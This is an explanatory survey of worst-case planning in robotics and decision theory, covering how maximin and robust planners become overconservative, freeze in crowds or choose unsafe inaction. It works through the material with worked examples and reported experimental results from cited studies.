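# Overconservatism, paralysis and unsafe inaction in worst-case planners

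## What a worst-case planner is and why it may choose to do nothing

Worst-case planning is a method for choosing actions when their outcomes are uncertain. A worst-case planner works out how badly each available plan could turn out under any description of the world it still considers possible, then picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. Roboticists, control engineers, economists and machine-learning researchers use versions of this method, which they call maximin, minimax or robust optimisation depending on the field. They use it because it guarantees that the chosen plan will do at least as well as the worst case the planner computed, provided the truth is among the possibilities it considered.

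Guarding against the worst case can lead a planner to reject a plan that would almost always go well, because of one remote way it could go badly, and choose a more modest one. The plan it chooses is often the one that changes least, such as keeping to the routine, stopping, or never starting. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, the economist Harsanyi criticised the philosopher John Rawls for basing a theory of justice on the maximin rule, which Harsanyi thought would lead to absurd decisions. A further difficulty is that when a machine acts in the physical world, stopping can hurt people too.

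### The objective

A *world model* describes what follows from each action in each situation, and may be learned from data. The simplest kind of planner fits one such model and picks the plan that scores best in it. A worst-case planner considers many models that it treats as possible, called its *uncertainty set*. A larger set makes the planner more cautious.

One common way to build the set starts from counts. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, takes the observed frequencies of what followed each action and then admits every model whose probabilities lie within some small distance of those frequencies. The distance can depend on how much data there is, so that an action with ten thousand recorded trials gets a narrow band and an action with two gets a wide one. The planner then solves

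maximise over plans π: [ minimum over models M in the uncertainty set of V(π, M) ]

where V(π, M) is the value of plan π if model M is true, usually the average total reward. (The guarantee therefore covers the average result under the true model. A single run can still go worse through bad luck.)

The formula can be read as a game in which the planner commits to a plan, and then an imagined opponent, called Nature in the literature, picks the model that gives that plan the lowest reward. The game is a way to compute a lower bound on the plan's reward. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, writes the same rule for costs instead of rewards, as a minimum over actions of a maximum over Nature's moves, and mentions its joking name, Murphy's Law. When a plan runs over many steps, the opponent's bad choices can accumulate, which makes long plans look worse.

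Worst-case planning is a strong form of *pessimism*, which here means rating an action below the best estimate of its value because its consequences are uncertain. One milder form is to subtract from each predicted reward a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty.

### Why one good model is not enough

Worst-case planning is needed because a planner cannot simply fit the most accurate model available and trust it. The planner compares many candidate plans and keeps those with the best predicted scores. A plan can score well either because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search has more chances to find plans the model is wrong about.

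Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this directly. In one of their tasks, an agent must move between two rooms through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in the simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 30, the planner failed on 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. The model's predicted cost distinguished failures from successes about as well as a coin toss.

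The effect varies a lot across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six lost 8 per cent or less, including two that lost none.

The model's errors can be mundane. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm has to pick up a cube, and one learned model predicts that grasps which miss the cube will still attach it to the arm. Extra search does not help with this. The remedy was to let the planner fail, collect the failures and retrain the model on them, which raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent. This is an attractive alternative to planning for the worst when failures do little harm, but much less so when each failure breaks something.

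*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of plans in opposite orders, so that choosing the better plan under one model is a mistake under the other. It proves that such a pair always exists when the planner can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small range, unless the two models rank every plan identically or one of them rates all plans the same. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal plans does not remove the problem. The reversal may be tiny, however. The paper bounds its size at roughly the model's error times the square of the planning horizon, which is about 100 times the error for a horizon of ten steps and about 10,000 times for a hundred. Short plans in accurate models may therefore be safe.

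An uncertainty set protects against this because a plan that succeeds only through one model's mistake tends to score badly in the others. The protection fails if every model in the set shares the mistake. Good plans in unfamiliar situations also score badly. *SAFER* (2026), a work on autonomous driving, says that methods that keep an agent where its model is reliable give up any improvement that lies outside the model's coverage.

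### Three plans and five models

A small example shows how the retreat happens. Suppose a delivery robot can wait at its depot, take its usual route, or try a new, faster one. The table gives the payoff of each plan under five models. The last column gives the worst-case planner's choice when the uncertainty set contains the model in that row and those in all the rows above it.

| Model | Wait | Usual route | New route | Worst-case choice |
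|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Both routes clear | 0 | 5 | 10 | New route |
| 2. New route washed out | 0 | 4 | −20 | Usual route |
| 3. Usual route badly delayed as well | 0 | −2 | −20 | Wait |
| 4. Depot about to flood | −30 | −2 | −20 | Usual route |
| 5. Flood everywhere | −30 | −30 | −30 | Tie |

With model 1 alone, the planner takes the new route for a payoff of 10. Adding model 2 lowers the new route's worst outcome to −20, so the planner switches to the usual route, whose worst outcome is 4. Adding model 3 lowers the usual route's worst outcome to −2. Waiting yields 0 in all three models, so the robot stays in the depot. In model 4, the depot is the most dangerous place to be. Adding this model lowers the worst outcome of waiting to −30, and the robot goes back to its usual route. With model 5 added, every plan has a worst outcome of −30, so the planner has no basis for choosing.

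So more caution, in the sense of a larger set, does not always lead to less action. Enlarging the set sent the robot into the depot and then out again. In some models of monetary policy, a central bank that plans for the worst case moves interest rates more than one that trusts its best estimate.

Now suppose the probabilities are known to be 90 per cent for model 1, 6 for model 2, 3 for model 3 and 1 for model 4. The expected payoffs are 7.0 for the new route, 4.66 for the usual route and −0.3 for waiting. The planner chose to wait when its set contained three models, but waiting has the lowest expected payoff and the worst possible outcome. The planner could not account for that outcome because its set did not yet include the flood at the depot.

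Familiar plans do well under the worst-case rule because their outcomes vary less from model to model. Across the first four models, the usual route ranges from 5 down to −2, and the new route from 10 down to −20. This difference comes partly from the world and partly from how people build the set of models. If the band around each estimate narrows with data, as in Grand-Clément's construction, then the set contains the fewest bad models for whatever the robot has done most often. A new plan starts with a wide band, and a planner that never tries it never collects the data that would narrow the band. A familiar plan that reliably goes badly still does badly under the rule, because familiarity only removes the penalty for being unknown.

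### When waiting wins

The planner chose to wait in the example because none of the three models in the set made waiting harmful. It would still have waited if waiting had been slightly harmful, with a value of −1 in some model, because the usual route's worst value was −2. A worst-case planner waits whenever the worst outcome of waiting is better than the worst outcome of every other action.

In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, the economists Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) consider a policy maker who must either adopt a new policy or keep the status quo, with data that cannot fully settle which is better. They prove that the maximin rule keeps the status quo, whatever the data, if the status quo's worst possible result is no worse than its worst result in the states where the new policy offers no improvement. In those states no rule can do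 better than the status quo, so no rule can guarantee more than the status quo's worst result there. If that is also its worst result anywhere, keeping the status quo achieves the best possible guarantee.

The same logic applies to the robot's table. With models 1 to 3 in the set, the lowest payoff from waiting is 0, and no other action does better in model 3. Adding model 4 breaks the condition, because waiting has its lowest payoff in that model, where the usual route would have done far better.

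The result holds "whatever the data show" because Montiel Olea and colleagues judge a decision rule before the data arrive, over every state of the world, so favourable evidence never removes a bad state from consideration. A planner that updates its uncertainty set as observations come in can avoid this result to the extent that the observations rule out bad models. That depends on what the planner observes. A robot that stays in its depot, for example, learns little about the roads.

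### A set too large to choose from

The tie in the last row also occurs in real decision problems. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that when a new policy and the status quo could both turn out arbitrarily badly, every decision rule is typically maximin. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, make the same point about medical and social treatments. If some possible state gives the lowest conceivable outcome with and without treatment, any rule is optimal under maximin. A single model in which every plan gets the worst possible outcome therefore makes a worst-case planner rank all plans equally, even though that model has no bearing on which plan is better.

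Statisticians usually turn to regret instead, the gap between what a plan yields and what the best plan would have yielded in the same model. In the robot's table, the usual route has a largest regret of 5 (in model 1, where the new route would have earned 10), compared with 24 for the new route and 28 for waiting. Adding model 5, the universal flood, changes none of these figures because no plan does better than another there, so minimizing the largest regret favors the usual route with or without it. However, Guggenberger and colleagues show that every rule can tie on regret as well when the decision maker cares about a quantile of outcomes, such as the median, instead of the average.

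The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) reached a related conclusion about regulation in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even without proof that it is likely to cause significant harm. Sunstein calls this "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every option, including inaction, creates some risk. The principle therefore forbids every option, whereas the maximin rule scores them all the same, so neither helps the decision-maker choose.

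A builder might respond by keeping the set of possibilities small, but leaving out rare events weakens the guarantee. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, describes a robot that measures its distance to a wall by sonar. Occasionally the sonar misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the set of possible errors includes that event, worst-case reasoning can lead the robot to treat the sensor as useless and discard all its good readings. The robot can use the sensor if the event is excluded, but then the guarantee no longer holds when the sonar misses an echo.

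### Overconservatism, paralysis and unsafe inaction

LaValle also gives a much simpler example of the rule going wrong. A friend offers a choice between 1 euro in cash and a cheque for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. The worst case is 1 euro with the cash and nothing with the cheque, so the worst-case planner takes the cash. It does so even if the friend is rich and scrupulous, because the rule doesn't use such information. On expected value, the cheque is better unless its chance of bouncing is above 99.9 per cent.

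This is *overconservatism*, which means giving up more performance than the real risk justifies. LaValle makes the general point that for almost any worst-case decision, one can work backwards to a set of probabilities that would have produced the same choice, and that those probabilities put nearly all the weight on the bad outcomes. In the robot's case, with models 1 to 3 under consideration and the remaining probability on model 1, waiting has the best expected payoff only if model 3 has a probability above 71 per cent, compared with 3 per cent under the odds given earlier.

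Even so, not every worst-case choice is overconservative. With models 1 to 4 in its set, the planner takes the usual route and gives up 2.34 in expected payoff to avoid a 10 per cent chance of losing 20. Many sensible people would make that trade. Calling a choice overconservative requires some knowledge of the real risk, and people usually plan for the worst case because nobody has that knowledge. LaValle accepts that the worst-case model may be more suitable when reliable statistics are missing.

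*Paralysis* is the extreme case, in which the planner does nothing or cannot tell its options apart. Majumdar and Pavone, in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give the standard example of an autonomous car that "would never leave the garage" because its goal is never to crash. They place worst-case assessment at one end of a scale, as extreme risk aversion, and expected cost at the other, as risk neutrality, and argue for measures in between. One of these, conditional value at risk, averages over only the worst fraction of outcomes. For the robot with four weighted models, averaging over the worst half gives 4.32 for the usual route, 4.0 for the new one and −0.6 for waiting. Averaging over the worst 1 per cent gives the same figures as the worst case, while averaging over all outcomes makes the new route the best choice. Majumdar and Pavone accept worst-case assessment for some purposes,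 such as low-level control tasks like keeping a robot on a set path.

Overconservatism and paralysis describe how a planner chooses, while *unsafe inaction* describes harm that results from the planner taking the *status-quo action*, which may mean waiting, stopping, or carrying on with the existing policy. When the status-quo action is to do nothing, it is usually called the *null action*. A robot that waits in its depot with models 1 to 3 in its set is paralysed. If the depot then floods, its inaction was also unsafe. If the roads turn out to be impassable and the depot stays dry, waiting was the right choice. A planner can also be overconservative without standing still, by taking the usual route for years after the new one has proved safe.

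*The Law of Stop* (2026), a work on the legal power to halt AI agents, includes a larger-scale scenario in which halting an agent puts people at risk. The halt leaves a set of desalination plants down, their capacity takes days to return, and the population that drinks their water has no replacement in the meantime.

Many systems screen candidate actions with a safety test instead of solving the max-min problem. These systems need a *fallback*, the behaviour they switch to when no plan passes. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists four fallbacks, in order. The robot first brakes to a stop. If that fails, it backs up to the last state in which some action was safe, then searches again with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally asks a human to drive it remotely. The last step is an example of *deferral*, handing the decision to a human or a trusted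 policy. The paper also recommends that developers report how often the robot falls back alongside how often it collides, since a system that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful.

The whole sequence depends on its first step, braking, being safe in every state the robot will meet within its operating range. That may well be true on a warehouse floor. On a level crossing, or anywhere else that staying put is dangerous, assuming it amounts to removing model 4 from the set.

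## Robots that freeze in crowds

A small robot crossing a cafeteria can nearly always brake safely, but it never reaches the other side if its planner calls for braking at every moment. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *TASC* (2026), a work on service robots, still lists freezing as a weakness of planners that do not model how people make room.

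### Predictions that spread until they fill the corridor

To avoid people, a planner has to predict where they will be. A simple way is to assume that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, give or take some random acceleration, and to correct the estimate whenever a sensor sees them. There are no sightings yet to correct predictions of future positions, so the region where the person might be grows the further ahead the planner looks. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this an "uncertainty explosion". For a planner that must stay out of the whole region, that region is the uncertainty set.

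Suppose a pedestrian of radius 0.3 m stands in the middle of a corridor 4 m wide, and the predicted region grows by 0.5 m per second in every direction. After t seconds, the gap on each side is 2 − 0.3 − 0.5t, or 1.7 − 0.5t metres. A robot 0.6 m wide fits through until t = 2.2 seconds. If the robot needs three seconds to draw level with the pedestrian, the predicted gap by then is only 0.2 m, so the planner finds no way past even if the pedestrian never moves.

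If the planner can count on seeing the pedestrian again every half second, it still can't tell where the pedestrian will be in three seconds, but its information at that point will be at most half a second old. The region will then extend at most 0.25 m beyond the pedestrian's body and take up at most 1.1 m of the corridor. Wherever the pedestrian is, there will be a gap of at least 1.45 m on one side or the other. The robot can set off without knowing which side it will use, as long as it can change sides in time.

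Many robots keep observing and replanning as they move, but mistakenly evaluate each plan as if they would get no new observations. Du Toit and Burdick, whose work Trautman discusses, addressed this by holding the predicted uncertainty at the level of the sensor's noise, reasoning that the robot would replan anyway.

### Why perfect prediction is not enough

Trautman and Krause think this remedy misses the main cause of freezing in dense crowds, which is that planners ignore people's willingness to make room. Suppose three pedestrians of the same size are side by side in the corridor, evenly spaced. Their bodies take up 1.8 m, and the remaining 2.2 m splits into four gaps of 0.55 m. The robot can't fit through any of them, even if the planner predicts exactly where each person will walk. But if one of the outer pedestrians moved 10 cm inward, the gap by the wall would be 0.65 m, and the robot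 could pass.

Trautman proves this. If the planner knows every person's future path, the path cost of the robot's best route depends only on the space those paths leave free. Adding people to a room of fixed size uses up that space, so the lowest achievable cost rises without limit. Uncertainty about the paths means that people might occupy even more of the room, which can only raise the cost. Perfect individual prediction is therefore the best case for such a planner, and even then the planner fails once the crowd is dense enough.

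The proof assumes that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does. It also doesn't specify how dense the crowd must be, and Trautman accepts that better individual predictions work below some density. His claim that individual uncertainty has "little to do with" freezing is therefore right about the three people walking abreast but goes too far for the lone pedestrian in the corridor, where the robot freezes only because the region the pedestrian might occupy keeps spreading.

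A worst-case planner cannot stop the robot from freezing by adding a model in which people step aside, because adding a model never raises a plan's worst-case value. To get the robot moving, the planner has to drop the models in which nobody makes room, or give them less weight. The robot then risks colliding with people who do not make room.

### Predicting the robot and the people together

Trautman's remedy treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It starts with a separate forecast for the robot and each person, in the form of a probability distribution over whole paths. It then multiplies these forecasts by a factor for every pair at every time step:

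1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety distance and α is a number just below 1. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two paths meet, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. The planner samples paths for everyone, weights each combination by these factors, and steers the robot along its part of the most probable combination. Combinations in which everyone swerves a little get high weights, so the planner can head for an opening that does not exist yet. Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

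He first tested the method on more than eight minutes of video filmed from above a doorway at ETH Zurich. In each of ten runs, the planner received the start and goal of a real person who had walked through a crowd. The people in the video could not react to a simulated robot, but they had made room for that person, so the runs tested whether the planner would anticipate the opening. A noncooperative planner, which assumed that nobody would react, received the same task.

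The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the real pedestrians and 403 for the noncooperative planner, whose path was longer than the joint planner's in all ten runs. Trautman regarded any distance from a person above 13 pixels, about the width of a person's shoulders, as safe. Because of its detours, the noncooperative planner's closest approach averaged 28 pixels, compared with 23 for the joint planner. But in one run it came within 8 pixels of someone, while the joint planner never came closer than 12.

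A live trial of 488 runs then took place in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor at no more than 0.3 m per second, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre. Trautman followed the robot and pressed an emergency stop if it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision looked imminent, and he counted those runs as unsafe. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, and the joint planner in 19 per cent of 108.

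A simplified joint planner, which forecast individuals more crudely than the noncooperative planner did, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs. This is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because modelling cooperation helped more than forecasting each person well. Trautman both designed the joint planners and decided when to stop the robot, so the exact ratios may be biased, though bias alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. All of these planners usually failed above about 0.8 people per square metre.

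The noncooperative robot often got into trouble when it crept along the walls to avoid people, because it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. Another planner drove straight ahead and slowed down when a collision looked likely. In dense crowds it barely moved, and in effect it waited for the density to fall below 0.55 people per square metre. Waiting like this mostly causes delays in a cafeteria, but a stalled robotaxi can block a street.

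### When people do not make room

Trautman expected the joint planner to go around someone who keeps walking, because the person's observed path should outweigh the initial assumption of cooperation as the robot gets closer. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is always enough. The study simulated 20 pedestrians in a 12 m square and compared crowds in which everyone adjusted to the robot with crowds in which everyone ignored it and avoided only each other.

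The tests covered several learned policies, as well as BRNE, a later joint planner that Trautman co-authored, and ORCA, a widely used method that assumes each party does half of the avoiding. Each figure comes from 1,250 runs, and the path lengths include only successful runs.

| Planner | Success when everyone reacts | Success when nobody reacts | Path length when everyone reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
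| BRNE | 86.8% | 23.0% | 17.8 m |
| ORCA | 93.1% | 66.4% | 15.4 m |
| Policy trained on people who react | 99.2% | 59.5% | 10.7 m |
| Policy trained on people who ignore the robot | 100.0% | 97.2% | 16.2 m |
| RCRA, which estimates who reacts | 99.3% | 95.5% | 11.0 m |

BRNE collided in 76 per cent of the runs in which nobody reacted. The simulated robot could move at up to 1 m per second, over three times as fast as the one in the dining hall. The higher speed may have left less time to correct a wrong assumption.

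The policy trained on people who ignore the robot was safe in both crowds, but its paths were about 50 per cent longer than necessary when people would have let it through. The robot was overconservative but did not freeze. The simulated crowd had only about 0.14 people per square metre, so there was usually a way around. In a crowd as dense as the dining hall's, the same caution might well have stopped the robot.

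Santjoko and colleagues propose a remedy, RCRA, which starts from this cautious policy and adds a learned adjustment for people who make room. The adjustment gets stronger when the people near and ahead of the robot seem likely to react. Across five kinds of crowd, it shortened paths by 16.7 per cent but lowered the average success rate from 98.4 to 96.1 per cent. RCRA fails when it misclassifies an oblivious person as attentive and relies on room that the person never makes. Its estimates of who was attentive were right 85 per cent of the time in simulation and had a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent on recordings of real people. The trials with a physical robot did not test these estimates, because the researchers supplied the correct labels.

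### Learned navigation

Anyone training a navigation policy in simulation must decide whether the simulated people yield to the robot. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the pedestrians never react, so the robot can't succeed by pushing ahead and relying on them to move. The table suggests that a policy trained this way may take long detours around people who would have moved.

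In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a policy for much denser crowds, with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 m square, and tested it with up to 21. The robot reached its goal in more than 99 per cent of runs, but did so without a collision in only 86 per cent. ORCA stayed safe in these conditions but froze much more often. Zhang and colleagues discourage freezing by reducing the penalty for being close to people as the area around the robot fills up. Some adjustment of this kind is necessary, because the penalties from a dense crowd could otherwise outweigh any reward for progress. Still, a collision in roughly one run in seven would be hard to accept among real people. The simulated pedestrians also follow fixed rules, so the policy may do worse with people who respond differently.

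Another approach requires less cooperation from the people in the robot's way. In *HiCrowd* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues have the robot follow a group already heading in a suitable direction, using the room the group opens up. This reduced freezing in tests with replayed recordings and with simulated people who reacted to the robot. However, the method requires a suitable group. In Trautman's dining hall, people crossed in all directions between the food counters, so steady streams rarely formed.

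Freezing can also leave a robot lost. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, point out that a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot uses to work out its position. They combined a learned policy for moving through people with a second mode that sends the robot towards places with clear landmarks, which it can reach only if it can get through the crowd.

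### Safety regions that adapt to people's reactions

*Conformal prediction* uses past prediction errors to set the size of a region around a person's predicted position. With 99 earlier predictions, for example, the radius can be set to the 95th smallest error. If the next prediction is made under the same conditions, the person will be within that radius at least 95 per cent of the time. A planner that keeps the robot out of the region plans for the worst case inside it and accepts a small chance that the person is outside.

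The guarantee can fail when people react to the robot. A new radius changes the robot's path, which changes how people walk, so the errors measured earlier may no longer apply. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes the robot can observe, such as a rise in traffic density. The method generates artificial data for the current density and adds a margin for the difference between that data and reality. The method does not help if people stop yielding for a reason the robot can't observe.

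*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that accounts for how people react to the robot. It makes a first plan, simulates people's responses and measures the prediction errors in that simulation. It then uses those errors to set the radii of the regions around people's predicted positions, and plans again. With ten people, the regions contained the real paths 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent when the radii were calibrated without a robot present. Travel time was slightly shorter, at 11.1 seconds compared with 11.4, but the success rate was no better, at 98 runs out of 100 compared with 99.

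The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. The chance of avoiding everyone is at least 1 − αNT, where α is the error rate allowed for each prediction, N is the number of people and T is the number of time steps. With α = 0.05, ten people and five steps, the bound is −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95 per cent guarantee would require α = 0.001, which would enlarge the prediction regions and could block the corridor again. When the regions leave no route, the planner reuses its last workable plan, whose guarantee expires after 1.25 seconds. Huang and colleagues also used ORCA to move the people in both the planner's simulation and the test. If real people did less than their share of the avoiding, the radii would be wrong.

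Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, start with a radius large enough to be safe and shrink it gradually. They run the current plan many times and measure the radius q that the observed errors call for. If q is smaller than the current radius r, the next radius is

(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

where κ limits how much the prediction errors can change for each metre of change in the radius. In a simulation with drones, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. It was down to about 1 m after five rounds. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the radius settled near 0.78 and met its target of containing the pedestrian's path 90 per cent of the time. Fixed radii of about 0.54 allowed cheaper routes, but those regions almost never contained the whole path.

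This method still works when some people ignore the robot, as long as the test runs include such people. It can fail if people react more sharply than κ allows, or if the crowd's habits differ from those in the test runs. The car simulation also used 1,000 runs per update, which would be hard for a robot to collect in a real crowd. The method also needs a starting radius that is safe but still leaves a route. In the 4 m corridor with one pedestrian in the middle, any starting radius above 1.1 m blocks the way, so the robot never makes the runs that would justify a smaller one.

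## Robust Markov decision processes: how worst cases add up over many steps

The planner in the corridor example allowed for half a metre of movement per second, which is reasonable for a pedestrian. The problem was that it assumed the full half metre every second, in every direction at once. Long plans have this problem in any task, and the usual framework for studying it is the robust Markov decision process.

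A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, a reward for each move from one state to another, and the probabilities of where each action leads, which depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Rewards usually count for less the later they come, by a factor γ below 1 for each step. When the planner knows the probabilities P, the value v(s) of being in state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

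v(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A state's value is the average reward from its best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the task has a fixed end, the planner can compute the values backwards from the last step.

In the robust version, Nature, the imagined opponent, chooses the probabilities:

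v(s) = max over a of { min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ] }

Here U(s, a) contains every set of next-state probabilities that the planner treats as possible for action a in state s. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with the first efficient ways of computing this. The extra minimum is often easy to find. If U(s, a) gives a range for each probability, for instance, the planner can find the minimum by giving the worst next state as much probability as the ranges allow, then doing the same for the second worst, and so on.

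### Choosing the worst model separately in each state

The robust equation works only if Nature's choice in one state leaves its options in all other states unchanged. Uncertainty sets with this property are called *rectangular*. Suppose a road's chance of flooding is between 0 and 10 per cent on Monday, and likewise on Tuesday. On a graph with one day's chance on each axis, the possible pairs fill a square. If the two chances must be equal because they depend on the same drain, only pairs on the diagonal are possible. A planner that needs a rectangular set still has to guard against the whole square.

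A small example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can lower the guaranteed reward. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while a second action has the two probabilities swapped. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose p could be anything from 0 to 1. A planner that tosses a coin to choose between the actions reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, because ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½. But if the worst-case p is chosen separately for each action, it is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so both actions always lead to the bad state. The guaranteed reward drops from ½ a round to 0 because the model ignores the known fact that both actions share the same p. A planner using this model would choose to wait if waiting gave a reward of 0.3 a round.

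A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, makes Nature choose for all the actions in a state together. This rules out the contradictory model, although the best policy may then have to randomise, as the coin toss does. Nature still chooses independently in each state, so it can make every step of a long plan go badly.

People accept this pessimism because the alternative is hard to compute. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes planning with coupled probabilities as intractable in general, and replaces the coupled set with larger rectangular ones. Each larger set still contains every model in the original, so the planner's guarantee remains valid but is lower than it needs to be.

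### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a robot has to complete 20 steps in a row. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing, or 5 per cent if conditions at that step are bad. Success is worth 1, failure 0 and waiting 0.5. The table compares three planners that differ only in how many bad steps they allow for.

| Bad steps considered possible | Worst-case chance of success | Choice | Longest task the planner would attempt |
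|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | Attempt | 68 steps |
| At most 3 | 72% | Attempt | 56 steps |
| All of them | 36% | Wait | 13 steps |

The middle row is 0.99¹⁷ × 0.95³. The last row is the result for a rectangular set, which allows the worst case at every step.

If each step independently has a 5 per cent chance of being bad, the robot's true chance of success is 79 per cent. More than three steps are bad in only 1.6 per cent of attempts. Waiting is better only if at least 12 of the 20 steps are bad, which happens about once in 50 billion attempts. The planner in the last row gives up a 79 per cent chance of success to avoid something that will almost certainly never happen.

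This conclusion depends heavily on the steps being independent. Suppose instead that on one day in 20, ice makes all 20 steps bad. The average chance of success is still 79 per cent, so a robot that knows nothing about the weather should attempt the task rather than wait. But on icy days the robot will now actually face a 36 per cent chance of success, and it should wait.

The last column of the table shows the effect of task length. For a five-step task, the best estimate is 95 per cent and the rectangular worst case is 77 per cent. For 50 steps, the figures are 61 and 8 per cent. A planner can therefore seem sensible on every short task but refuse all the long ones, even though its assumptions about each step are the same.

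### Guarding against bad luck as well

All three planners in the table average over chance outcomes, so even the most pessimistic one counts a 36 per cent chance of success towards the task's value. Heger (1994) proposed a stricter criterion that judges a policy by its worst possible outcome, even when the planner knows all the probabilities. Under this criterion, the 20-step task is worth 0 because it can fail. A single step with a one-in-a-million chance of failure is also worth 0, so the planner would choose any guaranteed payment over it, however small.

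*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces Heger's own example, which is more favourable to the criterion. One policy earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while another always earns 310. Both also collect the same small reward later. Many people would accept 1 less on average to raise the worst outcome by 266.

Heger also turned the criterion into a learning method. The agent keeps an estimate Q̂ of what each action is worth in each state, and after every move it updates the estimate:

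Q̂(s, a) ← min { Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) }

Because of the minimum, an action's estimated value can fall but never rise. If the action goes wrong once in a thousand tries, the other 999 do not bring the estimate back up.

Gaskett (2003) tested this method in a simulated world with a cliff, where the agent's moves have random outcomes. García and Fernández report that an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate showed "extreme pessimism". *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) summarises the result by saying that such pessimism does more harm than good. This is unsurprising given the update rule. If a run of slips could carry the agent over the edge from anywhere, a path along the edge and a path well away from it can both end up with the value of a fall, so the agent has little reason to prefer the safer path.

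Gaskett's softer version values an action as if, at each later step, the agent will take the worst available action with some fixed probability and the best one otherwise. When that probability is zero, this is ordinary Q-learning, the method that Heger adapted. The caution still builds up over time. If the probability is 10 per cent, the valuation assumes the agent has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without taking the worst action.

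### Limiting how often things go wrong

Optimisation researchers had already met a similar problem in single-step decisions. Soyster's method (1973) protects a plan by setting every uncertain quantity to its worst value at once. Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the user choose how many of the quantities can go wrong together. In one of their examples, a planner picks from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit. Full protection lowered the value of the selection by 5.5 per cent. Protecting against about 37 items at their heaviest lowered it by about 1.5 per cent and kept the chance of exceeding the limit below 1 per cent. So nearly three-quarters of the value lost under full protection came from guarding against combinations that would hardly ever occur.

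Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, applied this idea to Markov decision processes. Nature has a budget: it can depart from the planner's best estimates at most D times. With D = 0 the planner trusts its estimates completely, and with D equal to the number of steps it is back to the rectangular worst case. To help choose D, Mannor and colleagues prove a bound for departures that occur independently. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of departures is no more than

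A + (L / 3) × [ 1 + √(1 + 18A / L) ]

where A is the expected number of departures and L is the natural logarithm of 1/δ. In the 20-step task with independent bad steps, A is 1. Setting δ to 0.01 gives a bound of 5.9, so a planner that guards against five bad steps is covered at least 99 per cent of the time. Its worst-case chance of success is 67 per cent, and it attempts the task.

The budget is easy to handle if the planner can see each departure once it has happened, as with a storm or a market crash. The planner then treats the remaining budget as part of the state, which multiplies the number of states by D + 1, and works backwards from the end as before. At every step, Nature either follows the estimates and keeps its budget or departs from them and uses up one departure. The problem is much harder if Nature fixes the affected states in advance and the planner never observes which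 they are. Mannor and colleagues prove that this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, but it becomes manageable if only the rewards are uncertain.

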